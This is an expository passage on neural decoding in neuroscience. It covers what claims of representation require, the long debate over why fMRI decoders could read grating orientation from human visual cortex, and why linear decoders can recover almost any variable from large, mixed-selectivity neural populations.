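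But he thinks such evidence shows only that the cat behaves *as if* it represented the position, not that the firing rate of some group of cells is the representation. He prefers to think of representing as a process by which an animal anticipates what its actions will lead to, though he admits that this view raises more questions than it answers. He also accepts the word "code" for a few problems that resemble communication, such as how the eye turns light into neural signals, or how the retina fits what it sends into the narrow optic nerve.

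### What "represents" might require

Later authors have tried to keep the word "representation" and state what it commits a researcher to. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, propose three aspects:

- Correlation: the activity goes with the thing it represents.
- Causal role: the activity has a characteristic effect on behaviour.
- Teleology: the behaviour, and so the representation, serves some goal or purpose.

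Decoding can establish only the correlation, not the other two. Teleology, meaning what a state is for, is included to make error possible. An earlier version, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, 2021), required a justification that specifies when a representation is a *mis*representation. Suppose a novice's brain enters the same state for beeches and for some hornbeams. Correlation alone gives no reason to call the hornbeam cases mistakes, because the state might correlate with "beech or hornbeam". They are mistakes only if the state is for recognising beeches. This problem is easy to miss in a decoding study, because the labels fix in advance what counts as an error.

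Pohl and colleagues add specificity and invariance to the sensitivity and functionality discussed in the previous section, and they give formulas for all but functionality. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes for an unripe green apple, 20 for an unripe red one, 30 for a ripe green one and 40 for a ripe red one, and all four kinds are equally common. Here s is ripeness, n is colour and r is the response.

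| Dimension | Measure | This cell | What decoding can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the response is informative about ripeness | I(s; r) / H(s) | 1 | A minimum value |
| Specificity: ripeness explains most changes in the response | I(s; r) / H(r) | 0.5 | A minimum for the numerator; H(r) needs its own estimate |
| Invariance: at a fixed ripeness, colour makes no difference | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) | 0 | That invariance fails, if colour can be decoded at a fixed ripeness |
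| Functionality: later processes use the response for ripeness | No formula, because the claim is causal | Unknown | Nothing by itself |

A decoder with a threshold of 25 spikes would classify every apple correctly. Yet half of the variability in the cell's response is unrelated to ripeness, and nobody knows whether any other cell uses that response.

Even the sensitivity figure is only a minimum, as Pohl and colleagues explain. Suppose a decoder gives a probability for each possible stimulus. Its average logarithmic loss, E[−log p(s|r)], can't be lower than H(s|r), the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains once the response is known, and it equals H(s|r) only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. If ripeness and colour each have 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, a loss of 0.4 bits for ripeness means that sensitivity to it is at least 0.6 bits, and a loss of 0.6 bits for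 colour means that sensitivity to it is at least 0.4 bits. These figures don't show that the area is more sensitive to ripeness, because the colour decoder may have missed a nonlinear relationship.

This is also why a failure to decode colour at a fixed ripeness is poor evidence of invariance. Pohl and colleagues add that people use decoders for two purposes. A decoder used to measure sensitivity should be as flexible as the data allow, while one used to model the brain's own readout should be restricted to what neurons could compute. The same accuracy score means different things in the two cases.

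Causal evidence doesn't make the other dimensions redundant. Magnetically stimulating the parietal cortex has impaired number processing in people, and inactivating number-sensitive neurons there with drugs has impaired it in monkeys. That is good evidence of functionality. But in one fMRI study, the number of items that a patch of parietal cortex preferred depended on how large the items were, so the area may represent some mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that neurons may be tuned to number itself only when the task requires it.

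Not everyone thinks these frameworks help. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues and others overstate how much positing neural representations helps neuroscientists explain and predict. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think the word has to stay ambiguous for now, because nobody yet knows how to reach the kind of understanding that the concept is meant to provide. They may be right about the word, but a study can still report separately whether it decoded a variable, held the obvious confounds fixed, and tested if anything downstream depends on the activity, without first defining "representation".

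## What did fMRI decoders pick up when they read orientation from visual cortex?

In 2005, two groups decoded orientation from human fMRI, and researchers spent well over a decade arguing about what the decoders had detected. They disagreed about whether the decoders worked because neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) are tuned to orientation. Hardly anyone doubted the tuning itself. Neuroscientists had recorded orientation-tuned cells in V1 since the late 1950s, and by 2005 they also knew how those cells were laid out in cats and monkeys.

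### Columns finer than a voxel

V1 cells that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns that run through the depth of the cortex, and neighbouring columns prefer slightly different orientations. A full set of columns covering every orientation takes up about 2 by 2 millimetres of human V1, according to *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* (Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues, 2011). Both 2005 groups used voxels 3 millimetres on a side, so each voxel included columns for every orientation and might be expected to respond equally to all of them.

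A voxel could still end up with a preference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each column prefers one of four orientations, and gives 10 units of signal for that orientation and 5 for any other. If each type of column fills a quarter of the voxel, the response is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5 = 6.25 for every orientation. If vertical columns fill 28 per cent and the other three types 24 per cent each, the response is 6.4 to a vertical line and 6.2 to the others. A difference of 3 per cent is too small to be much use in one noisy voxel, but other voxels would slightly prefer other orientations, and a decoder could combine hundreds of these small preferences.

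### The two experiments of 2005

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people a ring-shaped grating (a patch of stripes) in one of eight orientations for 16 seconds at a time. The stripes kept jumping to new positions, so the brightness of any one point on the screen did not indicate the orientation. For each orientation, the decoder computed a weighted sum of the signals from 400 voxels in V1 and neighbouring V2, then chose the orientation with the largest sum.

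The decoder's root mean square error was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees in the four participants. Guessing at random among the eight orientations, which were 22.5 degrees apart, would give an error of 52.8 degrees. For two of the participants, Kamitani and Tong also trained the decoder on one session and tested it on another a month or more later, and the errors barely grew.

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, used gratings at only two orientations, 45 degrees to the left and to the right. From a single brain image, a linear decoder using up to 100 V1 voxels identified the orientation correctly about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Using the best single voxel gave about 60 per cent, and the average response of V1 didn't differ between the two gratings.

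In a second experiment, Haynes and Rees flashed each grating so briefly between other patterns that the participants couldn't tell which way it leaned. The participants answered correctly 50.3 per cent of the time, while the decoder was right about 57 per cent of the time. This effect is small, but the decoder beat chance in all four people. V1 therefore held information about the orientation that the participants could not use to report it.

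Both groups favoured uneven sampling of columns as the explanation, and both ran simulations to see if it was plausible. Haynes and Rees used published maps of monkey columns and found that voxels the size of theirs should show a moderate orientation preference. Kamitani and Tong simulated a row of columns sampled by large voxels, with small random shifts to imitate head movement. The decoder failed when preferred orientation changed with perfect regularity along the row, but with some irregularity added, it did about as well as it had on real brain data. The simulations showed that uneven sampling could produce such results, but another source could produce them too.

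### A map across the visual field

The main rival explanation was a preference for radial orientations, those that point towards the spot where the person is looking. A voxel that responds to the area directly above that spot would prefer vertical lines, and one that responds to the area directly to its right would prefer horizontal lines. Neighbouring voxels would share a preference, so the pattern would be coarse enough for fMRI to pick up without any contribution from irregular columns.

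Kamitani and Tong had checked whether a radial preference explained their results. They divided the voxels into 16 sectors according to direction from the centre of gaze and gave every sector the same average response on every trial. The decoder's typical error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, so they concluded that the preference contributed little. Haynes and Rees found no sign of one in their data.

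Freeman and colleagues looked for the map directly. Three people watched a grating that turned slowly through 16 orientations every 24 seconds, and each voxel's response rose and fell once per cycle. The time of the peak gave the voxel's preferred orientation. In a separate session, a pair of wedges swept round the visual field, which gave each voxel's preferred direction from the centre of gaze. The two preferences had a correlation of 0.52 across voxels. Freeman and colleagues think earlier studies missed the map because seeing it takes cleaner data than decoding orientation does. When they showed one participant separate gratings in random order, much as the earlier experiments had, the correlation was only 0.20.

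They then tested whether decoding depended on the map. First they averaged together voxels that responded to the same direction in the visual field, which should wash out any quirks of individual voxels. Decoding stayed well above chance even with very few groups, whereas it fell to chance when they averaged the same number of voxels at random. Next they removed the map. If y is a voxel's response over time and x is a sine wave that peaks when the grating is radial for that voxel, the remainder is

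r = y − ((y · x) / (x · x)) x

This subtracts from y the part that follows x. Accuracy fell from 54 per cent to 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Removing a sine wave with a random peak time lowered accuracy only to 43 per cent.

The remaining 20 per cent is a problem for the claim that the map is necessary. Freeman and colleagues attribute it to imperfect removal, since they measured the two maps on different days and with some noise. To estimate how much information imperfect removal would leave, they scanned two people twice with the wedges and used one scan to remove the position map from the other. About as much decodable information remained as they had found for orientation. This is consistent with the map accounting for all of the orientation decoding, but the remainder could still include a small contribution from columns.

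It also conflicts with Kamitani and Tong's check, possibly because setting every sector's average to the same value leaves differences between voxels within a sector. A decoder can still use the radial preference if it is stronger in some of those voxels than in others.

The decoder also worked across days. Kamitani and Tong took this as a sign that the orientation signals were physiologically stable. Freeman and colleagues think it makes the column account unlikely, because a person never lies in the scanner in exactly the same position twice, and a slight shift would change which columns each voxel samples. A shift of a millimetre hardly affects a map that spans the whole of V1.

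### Smoothing and spirals

Several researchers tried to find the spatial scale of the signal by blurring the images, which should lower accuracy if the decoder relied on differences between neighbouring voxels. In 2010 Op de Beeck argued against the column account because blurring did not seem to lower accuracy. The same year, Swisher and colleagues reported that blurring did lower accuracy, and that they could still decode orientation when they kept only the fine detail. They concluded that the signal came from irregular columns and the blood vessels that supply them.

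Freeman and colleagues repeated Swisher's analysis and got the same results for orientation. They then ran it on the wedges, where the decoder had to find a position in the visual field, and the curves were nearly identical. Position follows a large, smooth map that does not depend on orientation columns, so these results can't show that a decoder is reading columns. A large map can produce them because it also contains fine detail. V1's position map runs steadily in one direction, then reverses sharply at the border with V2, and the folds of the cortex add more irregularities.

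A better test would use patterns that a radial map responds to equally. Alink and colleagues used spirals balanced around the radial direction in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps…* (2013). They decoded ordinary gratings from V1 with 77 per cent accuracy and the spirals with 69 per cent. One would expect this drop if a radial map helps decoding, but the 69 per cent accuracy for spirals suggests that something else helps too.

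### The edge of the picture

All these explanations assumed that a decoder succeeds because V1 responds differently to different orientations. In 2014 Carlson pointed out that the stimulus itself might be responsible. In a model of V1, he found that activity near the edges of a grating changed with its orientation, even though the model had no built-in preference for any orientation.

Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues tested Carlson's proposal about edges on fMRI data in *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding in human visual cortex* (2017). They concluded that decoding doesn't have to rely on edges. Carlson was one of the four researchers, so he was helping to limit his own proposal.

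Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, extended Carlson's account from edges to any change in contrast. They called the effect vignetting, after the frame around a picture. It arises because an infinite grating would contain a single orientation and a single spatial frequency (stripes per degree of visual angle), but a frame spreads some of the grating's energy to other combinations of the two. The spectrum of the framed grating is the grating's spectrum convolved with the frame's, and the spread runs at right angles to the frame's edge.

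Suppose a grating has one cycle per degree and the edge shifts some of its energy by 0.2 cycles per degree. If the stripes meet the edge at right angles, the shift is perpendicular to the grating's frequency, so the new frequency is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, at a slightly different orientation. If the stripes run parallel to the edge, the shift adds to or subtracts from the frequency, giving 1.2 or 0.8. A group of neurons that covers all orientations but prefers about one cycle per degree will respond to most of the energy in the first case and less of it in the second. Radial stripes meet the rim of a ring at right angles, so radial gratings get the larger total response.

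The group therefore responds more to radial gratings even though it has no preferred orientation. Roth and colleagues confirmed this with a model whose filters cover all orientations evenly. They summed the filters' output across orientations, which should remove any orientation preference, but still got a radial map like the one Freeman and colleagues had found in 2011. Heeger and Merriam had both worked on the 2011 study, so this was another case of researchers revising their own account.

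The model also predicted an effect that an ordinary radial map would not produce. Roth and colleagues overlaid the gratings with a fixed pattern of either rings or wedges. The edges of rings run round the centre of gaze and should produce a radial preference. The edges of wedges point towards the centre, so the preference should turn by 90 degrees. In a study of 13 people, voxels' preferences turned by about 90 degrees when the overlay changed.

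A decoder trained with one overlay and tested with the other did worse than chance, which means its mistakes were consistent. Once Roth and colleagues shifted the orientation labels by 90 degrees, it did almost as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same overlay. A scientist who had used only one overlay would have had an accurate decoder and no evidence that its accuracy depended on the overlay.

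Smaller voxels should strengthen any signal from columns, because each voxel mixes fewer of them, but should not change the effect of the frame. The results looked the same with 0.9-millimetre voxels as with 2-millimetre ones. However, the model's predictions of individual voxels' preferences correlated only weakly with the measured preferences (0.26 and 0.20). Roth and colleagues attribute this to noise and the model's simplicity, and accept that other sources of orientation information may exist alongside the frame.

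Vignetting doesn't easily explain the spirals either. Spirals that tilt equally to either side of the radial direction meet a circular rim at the same angle, so the rim alone should not make them distinguishable.

### After the frame is accounted for

V1 could still have a radial map of its own, hidden by the effect of the frame. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, looked for one in scans of eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They fitted two models to every voxel. The first could use spatial frequency but had to treat all orientations equally, so any orientation preference in its output would come from vignetting. The second could weight orientations separately.

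The more flexible model explained no more of the response on average than the simpler one (about 3 per cent each), partly because it had 57 adjustable values, compared with 8 in the simpler model, and tended to fit noise. It did better in the voxels with the clearest signals, where the preferred orientations it estimated changed smoothly across the visual field and were mostly radial. This map barely changed when the researchers first subtracted everything the simpler model could explain.

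This is good evidence that V1 has a coarse orientation map that isn't caused by a frame, and a smooth map is hard to explain by random sampling of columns. Roth, Kay and Merriam say that this settles the debate, but it doesn't establish how much the 2005 decoders relied on the map, because the gratings used in 2005 had edges, and the edges affect responses in the same direction as the map.

Eye movements are another possible source of the decoded signal, because people's eyes may drift along the stripes they are looking at. Kamitani and Tong showed different gratings to the left and right of the centre at once. Activity in the visual cortex on each side predicted the grating in the opposite half of the visual field 96.1 per cent of the time and the other grating only 54.9 per cent of the time, which rules out anything that moves the whole image. A later study reported *No evidence for confounding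 orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions*. But the same group reported *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing* when participants had to attend to the gratings, so the contribution of eye movements may vary with the task.

Researchers now broadly accept that a frame can create orientation preferences, and that V1 voxels carry coarse signals that a decoder can use. They still disagree about how much other sources contribute. Roth, Heeger and Merriam have no doubt that coarse signals dominate at ordinary voxel sizes, and cite an earlier test in which shifting the scanner's slices by half a voxel left decoding accuracy unchanged. Alink's spirals and Wardle's results are evidence against any single-cause explanation. Voxels of this size may still carry signals from columns, but the results described here can be explained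 without them.

*Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) reports decoding two orientations from fMRI in two macaques, with about 66 per cent accuracy in V1 of both animals. In one of them, accuracy was 64 per cent in TEO, an area much further along the visual pathway. These accuracies show that the activity differs between the two gratings, but not whether the difference comes from columns, a coarse map or the limits of the display.

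### Where the source matters

A decoder can succeed for a reason unrelated to the code that neurons use. The decoders of 2005 led to a true conclusion, since V1 neurons are tuned to orientation, but the frame around the gratings could have produced a similar result in cells with no such tuning. Roth, Heeger and Merriam raise this worry about the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1, where another group had decoded orientation with fMRI and inferred that the cells are tuned to it. That group's gratings sat inside a ring, so vignetting may account for the result, and there is no long-established map of orientation columns in that area to support the inference independently.

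The effect also occurs outside fMRI. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* (2023) reports that the edges of a grating made individual cells in the mouse superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, look more selective for orientation.

Some conclusions from the same experiments hold regardless of what gave the voxels their orientation preferences. Kamitani and Tong also showed people two overlapping gratings and asked them to attend to one. A decoder trained on single gratings identified the attended one nearly 80 per cent of the time. The picture was the same whichever grating people attended to, so attention must have changed the activity in visual cortex.

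Comparisons of accuracy between areas are much less safe. Accuracy depends not only on how well the neurons are tuned, but also on how unevenly cells with different preferences are spread over the voxels, on any coarse bias, and on the size of the area. These other factors can explain why Seymour and colleagues' decoder, described earlier, identified motion better from V1 than from V5/MT+. Haynes and Rees found that accuracy fell from V1 to V2 and V3, but for similar reasons they did not conclude that the later areas lacked orientation signals.

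An even mixture of cells can hide a code from fMRI completely, which is probably why Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from fMRI in monkeys. Each voxel would then be like the one in the example that had equal shares of four kinds of column and gave 6.25 whatever the stimulus. Dubois and colleagues could tell that fMRI had missed information that was present because they had single-neuron recordings from the same areas, which most fMRI studies of people lack.

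## Why can so many variables be decoded from a large population of neurons?

fMRI can miss a variable when cells that prefer different values of it are evenly mixed. Recordings of many single neurons tend to have the opposite problem, because a linear decoder can find almost any variable in them, including some that the animal has no reason to care about. The explanation is mostly geometric and starts with a variable that no linear decoder can recover from two neurons.

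### Exactly one of two

Suppose neuron 1 responds (1) when a light is on and stays silent (0) when it is off, and neuron 2 does the same for a tone. An experimenter wants to decode whether exactly one of the light and the tone is on, a relation called exclusive-or. As with the two light sensors, no weighted sum can solve this problem. The patterns for "exactly one", (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same average as those for "both" and "neither", (1, 1) and (0, 0). Any weighted sum therefore also has the same average in the two groups, so no threshold can separate them.

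Now add neuron 3, which responds only when the light and the tone are both on. Weights of (1, 1, −2) and a threshold of ½ solve the problem:

| Condition | Responses (r₁, r₂, r₃) | r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Light only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Tone only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

A decoder can also use the three neurons to solve every other problem of this kind. For any target values t, the sum t(neither) + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ equals the target in all four conditions if w₁ = t(light) − t(neither), w₂ = t(tone) − t(neither) and w₃ = t(both) − t(light) − t(tone) + t(neither). The decoder can therefore sort the conditions into two groups in all 16 possible ways, counting the two that put everything in one group. Without neuron 3, it can sort them in 14 ways, all except exclusive-or and its reverse.

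Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, describe the difference as one of dimension. Each condition is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Neurons 1 and 2 put the four points at the corners of a flat square, and neuron 3 lifts one corner out of the plane to make a tetrahedron. If neuron 3 instead responded with r₁ + r₂, the points would stay on a plane, and adding more such neurons would not change that. A neuron that responds to a combination of variables has mixed selectivity. The selectivity is linear if the response is a weighted sum of each variable's separate effect, and only nonlinear mixed selectivity adds dimensions.

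### Counting the splits

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many splits a linear decoder can make in general. Take P patterns of activity across N neurons, and fix the threshold at zero. Assume that the patterns are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of two-way splits that some weighted sum achieves is then

C(P, N) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} binom(P−1, k)

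The formula comes from adding one pattern at a time. Every separable split of P patterns extends to a new pattern in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the new pattern, because tilting the boundary slightly then puts the pattern on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so there are C(P, N−1) such splits. Therefore C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1), which gives the binomial coefficients in the formula.

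Eight patterns can be split in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and three neurons give 2 × (1 + 7 + 21) = 58 of them.

| Neurons (N) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable splits of 8 patterns | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 198 | 240 | 254 | 256 |

*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that every split is separable once there are as many neurons as patterns, because the sum then includes every binomial coefficient. A nonzero threshold has the same effect as adding one neuron that always fires at the same rate. In the light and tone example, two neurons and a threshold therefore give C(4, 3) = 14 splits, and three neurons and a threshold give C(4, 4) = 16.

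For N neurons and P patterns, the fraction of splits a linear decoder can make equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses. This fraction is exactly one half when P = 2N, which *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) gives as the usual definition of a linear decoder's capacity. The fraction changes quickly on either side of that point. With 100 neurons, a decoder can make more than 99.9 per cent of the splits of 150 patterns, but fewer than 0.1 per cent of the splits of 250.

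If the patterns are single trials, this is why accuracy on the training trials is such weak evidence. The result is a bigger problem if the patterns are average responses to the conditions of an experiment, because a decoder that separates the averages may also work on new trials. Experiments often have a few dozen conditions or fewer, and laboratories now record hundreds of neurons. If the averages span enough dimensions, a linear decoder can separate any grouping of the conditions, however arbitrary.

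Cover's formula assumes general position, which fails when each neuron follows a single variable. If three neurons each follow a different binary variable, the eight combinations sit at the corners of a cube, and the four corners of any face lie on one plane. A decoder with a threshold can make 104 splits of these corners, but the formula gives 128. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) extends Cover's approach to patterns that violate the assumption in similar ways.

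### Neurons that mix

Recordings are needed to tell whether brains have the necessary dimensions. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. On each trial a monkey saw two different pictures in sequence, drawn from a set of four, and later had either to recognise the sequence or to reproduce it. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. If each neuron's activity reflected only the first picture, the second picture, the task, or a weighted sum of the three, the population's activity could span at most 8 dimensions.

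The researchers estimated how many of the 2²⁴ possible splits of the conditions a linear decoder could make on held-out trials. This number grows exponentially with the dimension of the neural activity, so they used it to estimate that dimension, which reached the maximum that the number of conditions allowed.

They also removed the selectivity of individual cells. For a given variable, they altered the spike counts so that no neuron's average response distinguished its values, but responses to particular combinations still differed. Each variable could still be decoded from the population. This is possible because a neuron may fire more in the recall task than in the other task after one sequence and less after another, so that its average is the same for both tasks. If every neuron's average matches exactly, the proof used for exclusive-or rules out a single weighted sum that sorts all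 the conditions. A decoder could still recover the variable from the responses to combinations by first identifying the condition.

When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimension of the neurons' responses dropped. The identity of the pictures could still be decoded accurately, so the monkeys had probably not missed or forgotten them. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses. This suggests that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixture to answer correctly, although a lapse of attention could instead have caused both the drop and the mistakes.

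Fusi and colleagues argue from these results that mixing is useful. About 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells respond during a task that a monkey has learned, so if each cell could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. They also argue that mixing makes the population more flexible. Two variables with k values each have k² combinations, but specialised neurons span at most 2k − 1 dimensions, including one for the threshold. With ten values each, that's 19 dimensions for 100 combinations, so a linear readout could produce only a small share of the responses that some task might require. Nonlinear mixing can raise the limit to 100 if different neurons mix the variables differently.

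Some tasks require exclusive-or. In one, a mouse in a virtual maze must combine an earlier cue with a later one to know which way to turn. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information per cell about this combination on trials where the mouse turned the wrong way. The cues were the same on correct and incorrect trials, so the difference can't come from what the mouse saw, but it could come from the mouse's choice or state.

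Neurons that combine variables can coexist with neurons selective for just one. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a study of monkeys comparing numbers, found some prefrontal neurons selective for only a number or only the decision, and others that combined them. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, conclude from a review of such work that signals can be separable at the population level even if no separate classes of cell carry them.

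### When almost everything is linearly decodable

High-dimensional population activity allows flexible readout, but it also makes linear decodability weaker evidence of what an area represents. The restriction to linear decoders was meant to exclude cases like the retina, but it excludes very little when the population is high-dimensional.

High-dimensional activity also does not have to result from learning a task. Fusi and colleagues point out that a layer of nonlinear neurons with random input weights produces mixed selectivity very efficiently, and that the fruit fly's olfactory system appears to be wired this way. If a decoder could tell from such a layer's activity that exactly one of two odours was present, it would succeed because of the random mixing. A later neuron could learn to extract the same variable, but the decoder's success would not be evidence that any neuron had done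 so.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the network had learned to report two of them. Linear decoders recovered all 35 from its last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96 per cent. A researcher who did not know about the training could have concluded that the layer represents whether a digit belongs to the group 1, 4, 5 and 7, although the network was never trained to report this.

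The same average over balanced splits, called shattering dimensionality, has turned out to be high in brains too. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports that it was near its maximum in every cortical region examined, although other measures of dimension changed along the cortical hierarchy and were higher in cognitive regions. If nearly every grouping of conditions can be linearly decoded from nearly every region, decoding one more grouping from a region is little evidence about what that region does.

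*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

Linear decoding is more informative when used to compare areas that hold similar total information. Pagan and colleagues recorded from inferotemporal and perirhinal cortex, two areas of the temporal lobe, in a monkey that was searching for target pictures among distractors. The areas contained similar amounts of information about the task, but a linear decoder extracted more of it from perirhinal cortex. This is evidence that the format of the information changes between the areas, though possibly no readout takes advantage of the change.

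### Noise and small samples

Cover's count includes every linearly separable grouping of conditions, however small the gap between the two groups. In the example of the light and the tone, suppose neuron 3 fires only a tenth as strongly as before, and all three neurons have independent noise of variance σ². Its weight must change from −2 to −20 to keep the two groups the same distance apart in the weighted sum. The variance of that sum, which is the sum of the squared weights times σ², rises from 6σ² to 402σ². The average responses are still linearly separable for exclusive-or, but on single trials a decoder may hardly beat chance.

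Noise can also make the dimension look higher than it is. Fusi and colleagues note that noise on any particular set of trials will push the four points of a flat square slightly out of their plane. A decoder can then find a boundary for exclusive-or that works on those trials but fails on new ones, so the estimate for prefrontal cortex relied on held-out trials.

Even held-out trials can give a misleading measure of decoding accuracy if the experimenter assembled them from separate recordings. Bernardi and colleagues had few neurons from any one session, so they built population responses by drawing each cell's spike count from a randomly chosen trial of the same condition. This discards the noise that the cells share, though they say they had little information about it anyway. Depending on the noise covariance, a decoder of simultaneously recorded activity could do better or worse.

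Extra dimensions also make a readout harder to train. In an example from Fusi and colleagues, an animal must judge which of two sounds is louder, using one neuron for each ear. A boundary fitted to six noisy trials in two dimensions can be badly tilted. The same six trials give a much better boundary if the readout first takes the difference between the two neurons' activity and then fits only a threshold.

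The step that produced Cover's formula also shows that a high-dimensional readout generalises poorly. Of the C(P, N) separable splits of P patterns, C(P, N−1) allow the next pattern to fall on either side. With eight patterns and three neurons, that is 16 of 58 splits. With eight neurons it is 254 of 256, so learning all eight conditions correctly almost never determines how the readout will classify a ninth.

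### Conditions left out of training

Bernardi and colleagues used this to test the format of neural representations. They recorded 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. The monkeys had learned to release a button for some of four images and to keep holding it for the others. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules, or context, applied. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in that context.

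Context, reward and action define eight conditions, which can again be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each split, the researchers trained a linear decoder on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged the accuracy over every choice of held-out conditions and called the result cross-condition generalisation performance. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test sets contain different trials of the same eight conditions.

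In the light and tone example, a decoder trained on all four conditions can perfectly decode both "the light is on" and "exactly one is on" (exclusive-or). If the training set includes only "neither" and "light only", the labels for these two variables are identical, so training produces the same decoder for both, one that follows neuron 1. On the held-out conditions, "tone only" and "both", this decoder is right both times about the light and wrong both times about exclusive-or.

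In the digit network, only the two variables that the network had learned to report generalised better than chance. In the monkeys, context could be decoded from dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy in the 900 milliseconds starting just after an image appeared, but generalisation to held-out conditions was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the image appeared, context could be decoded about equally well and generalisation reached about 80 per cent.

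A decoder for a variable can generalise well even if not every neuron specialises in a single variable. If separate groups of cells had followed context, reward and action, the eight averages would have formed the corners of a box, and a linear boundary could have separated only 7 of the 35 splits, but the decoders did well on nearly all of them. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that the averages form a distorted box, which keeps enough of its regular shape to support generalisation, while the distortion makes most splits decodable.

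Generalisation does not measure use. When the image appears, the monkey has to combine it with the context to choose an action, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this mixing may raise the dimension at that point. Context might therefore generalise worst in prefrontal cortex just when the area is using it. Conversely, a monkey could behave as this one did by using a large look-up table of past trials, with no general signal for context.

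The link with behaviour is also weaker than it first appears. On error trials, generalisation for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. The estimated drops in ordinary decoding accuracy were 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, nearly as large in the prefrontal areas, but they were about three times as uncertain and not significant. Ordinary decoding may therefore also be worse when monkeys err.

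The number study was a similar test in monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. The decision signal occupied a few dimensions that did not depend on the particular numbers, and a decoder could read it for pairs of numbers it had not been trained on.

### Five per cent of the neurons

High-dimensional populations also tend to be redundant. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) compared subsets of cells with the whole population, using recordings of 1,139 cells from the mouse retina and 630 from mouse V1. When the cells were chosen in the most favourable way, the similarity scores levelled off near their maximum at about 5 per cent of the neurons, or some 57 retinal cells and 32 cortical ones. Two common scores stayed near the maximum even when the cells were chosen at random.

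Most of these scores measure something slightly different from decoding accuracy. Representational similarity analysis, for example, tests whether the pairs of stimuli that produce similar patterns in the subset also do so in the whole population. The only true decoder among them, which labels a response by its nearest neighbours, sometimes did much worse on subsets made up of a few clusters of similar cells. In one dataset, its average accuracy was 80 per cent for widely spread cells and 20 per cent for clustered ones.

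Cover's count makes the plateau less surprising. Averaging the recordings over trials removes most of the noise, and there were 48 conditions (six stimuli moving in eight directions), so a few dozen neurons can supply about as many dimensions as there are patterns to separate. Decoding from single noisy trials would probably require more neurons.

Still, the result makes it hard to infer the brain's own readout from a decoder. If one cell in twenty can carry nearly as much information as the whole population, a later area connected to a small sample could receive nearly everything that the experimenter's decoder found, and many different samples might work. Some of the subsets with high scores were also unrepresentative, leaving out most of the known types of retinal ganglion cell, the cells that send the eye's output to the brain.

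Bertram and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained others with an extra objective that pushed the hidden units into groups specialised for particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent and the similarity scores barely changed, but a measure of how the units' own responses were organised fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks were also slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits, with 28 per cent correct against 32. The extra objective changed how sharply the units were tuned and how they were connected, as well as how they were grouped, so we can't tell from this experiment which change lowered accuracy on blurred digits.

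## Why can a decoder be more accurate than the animal?

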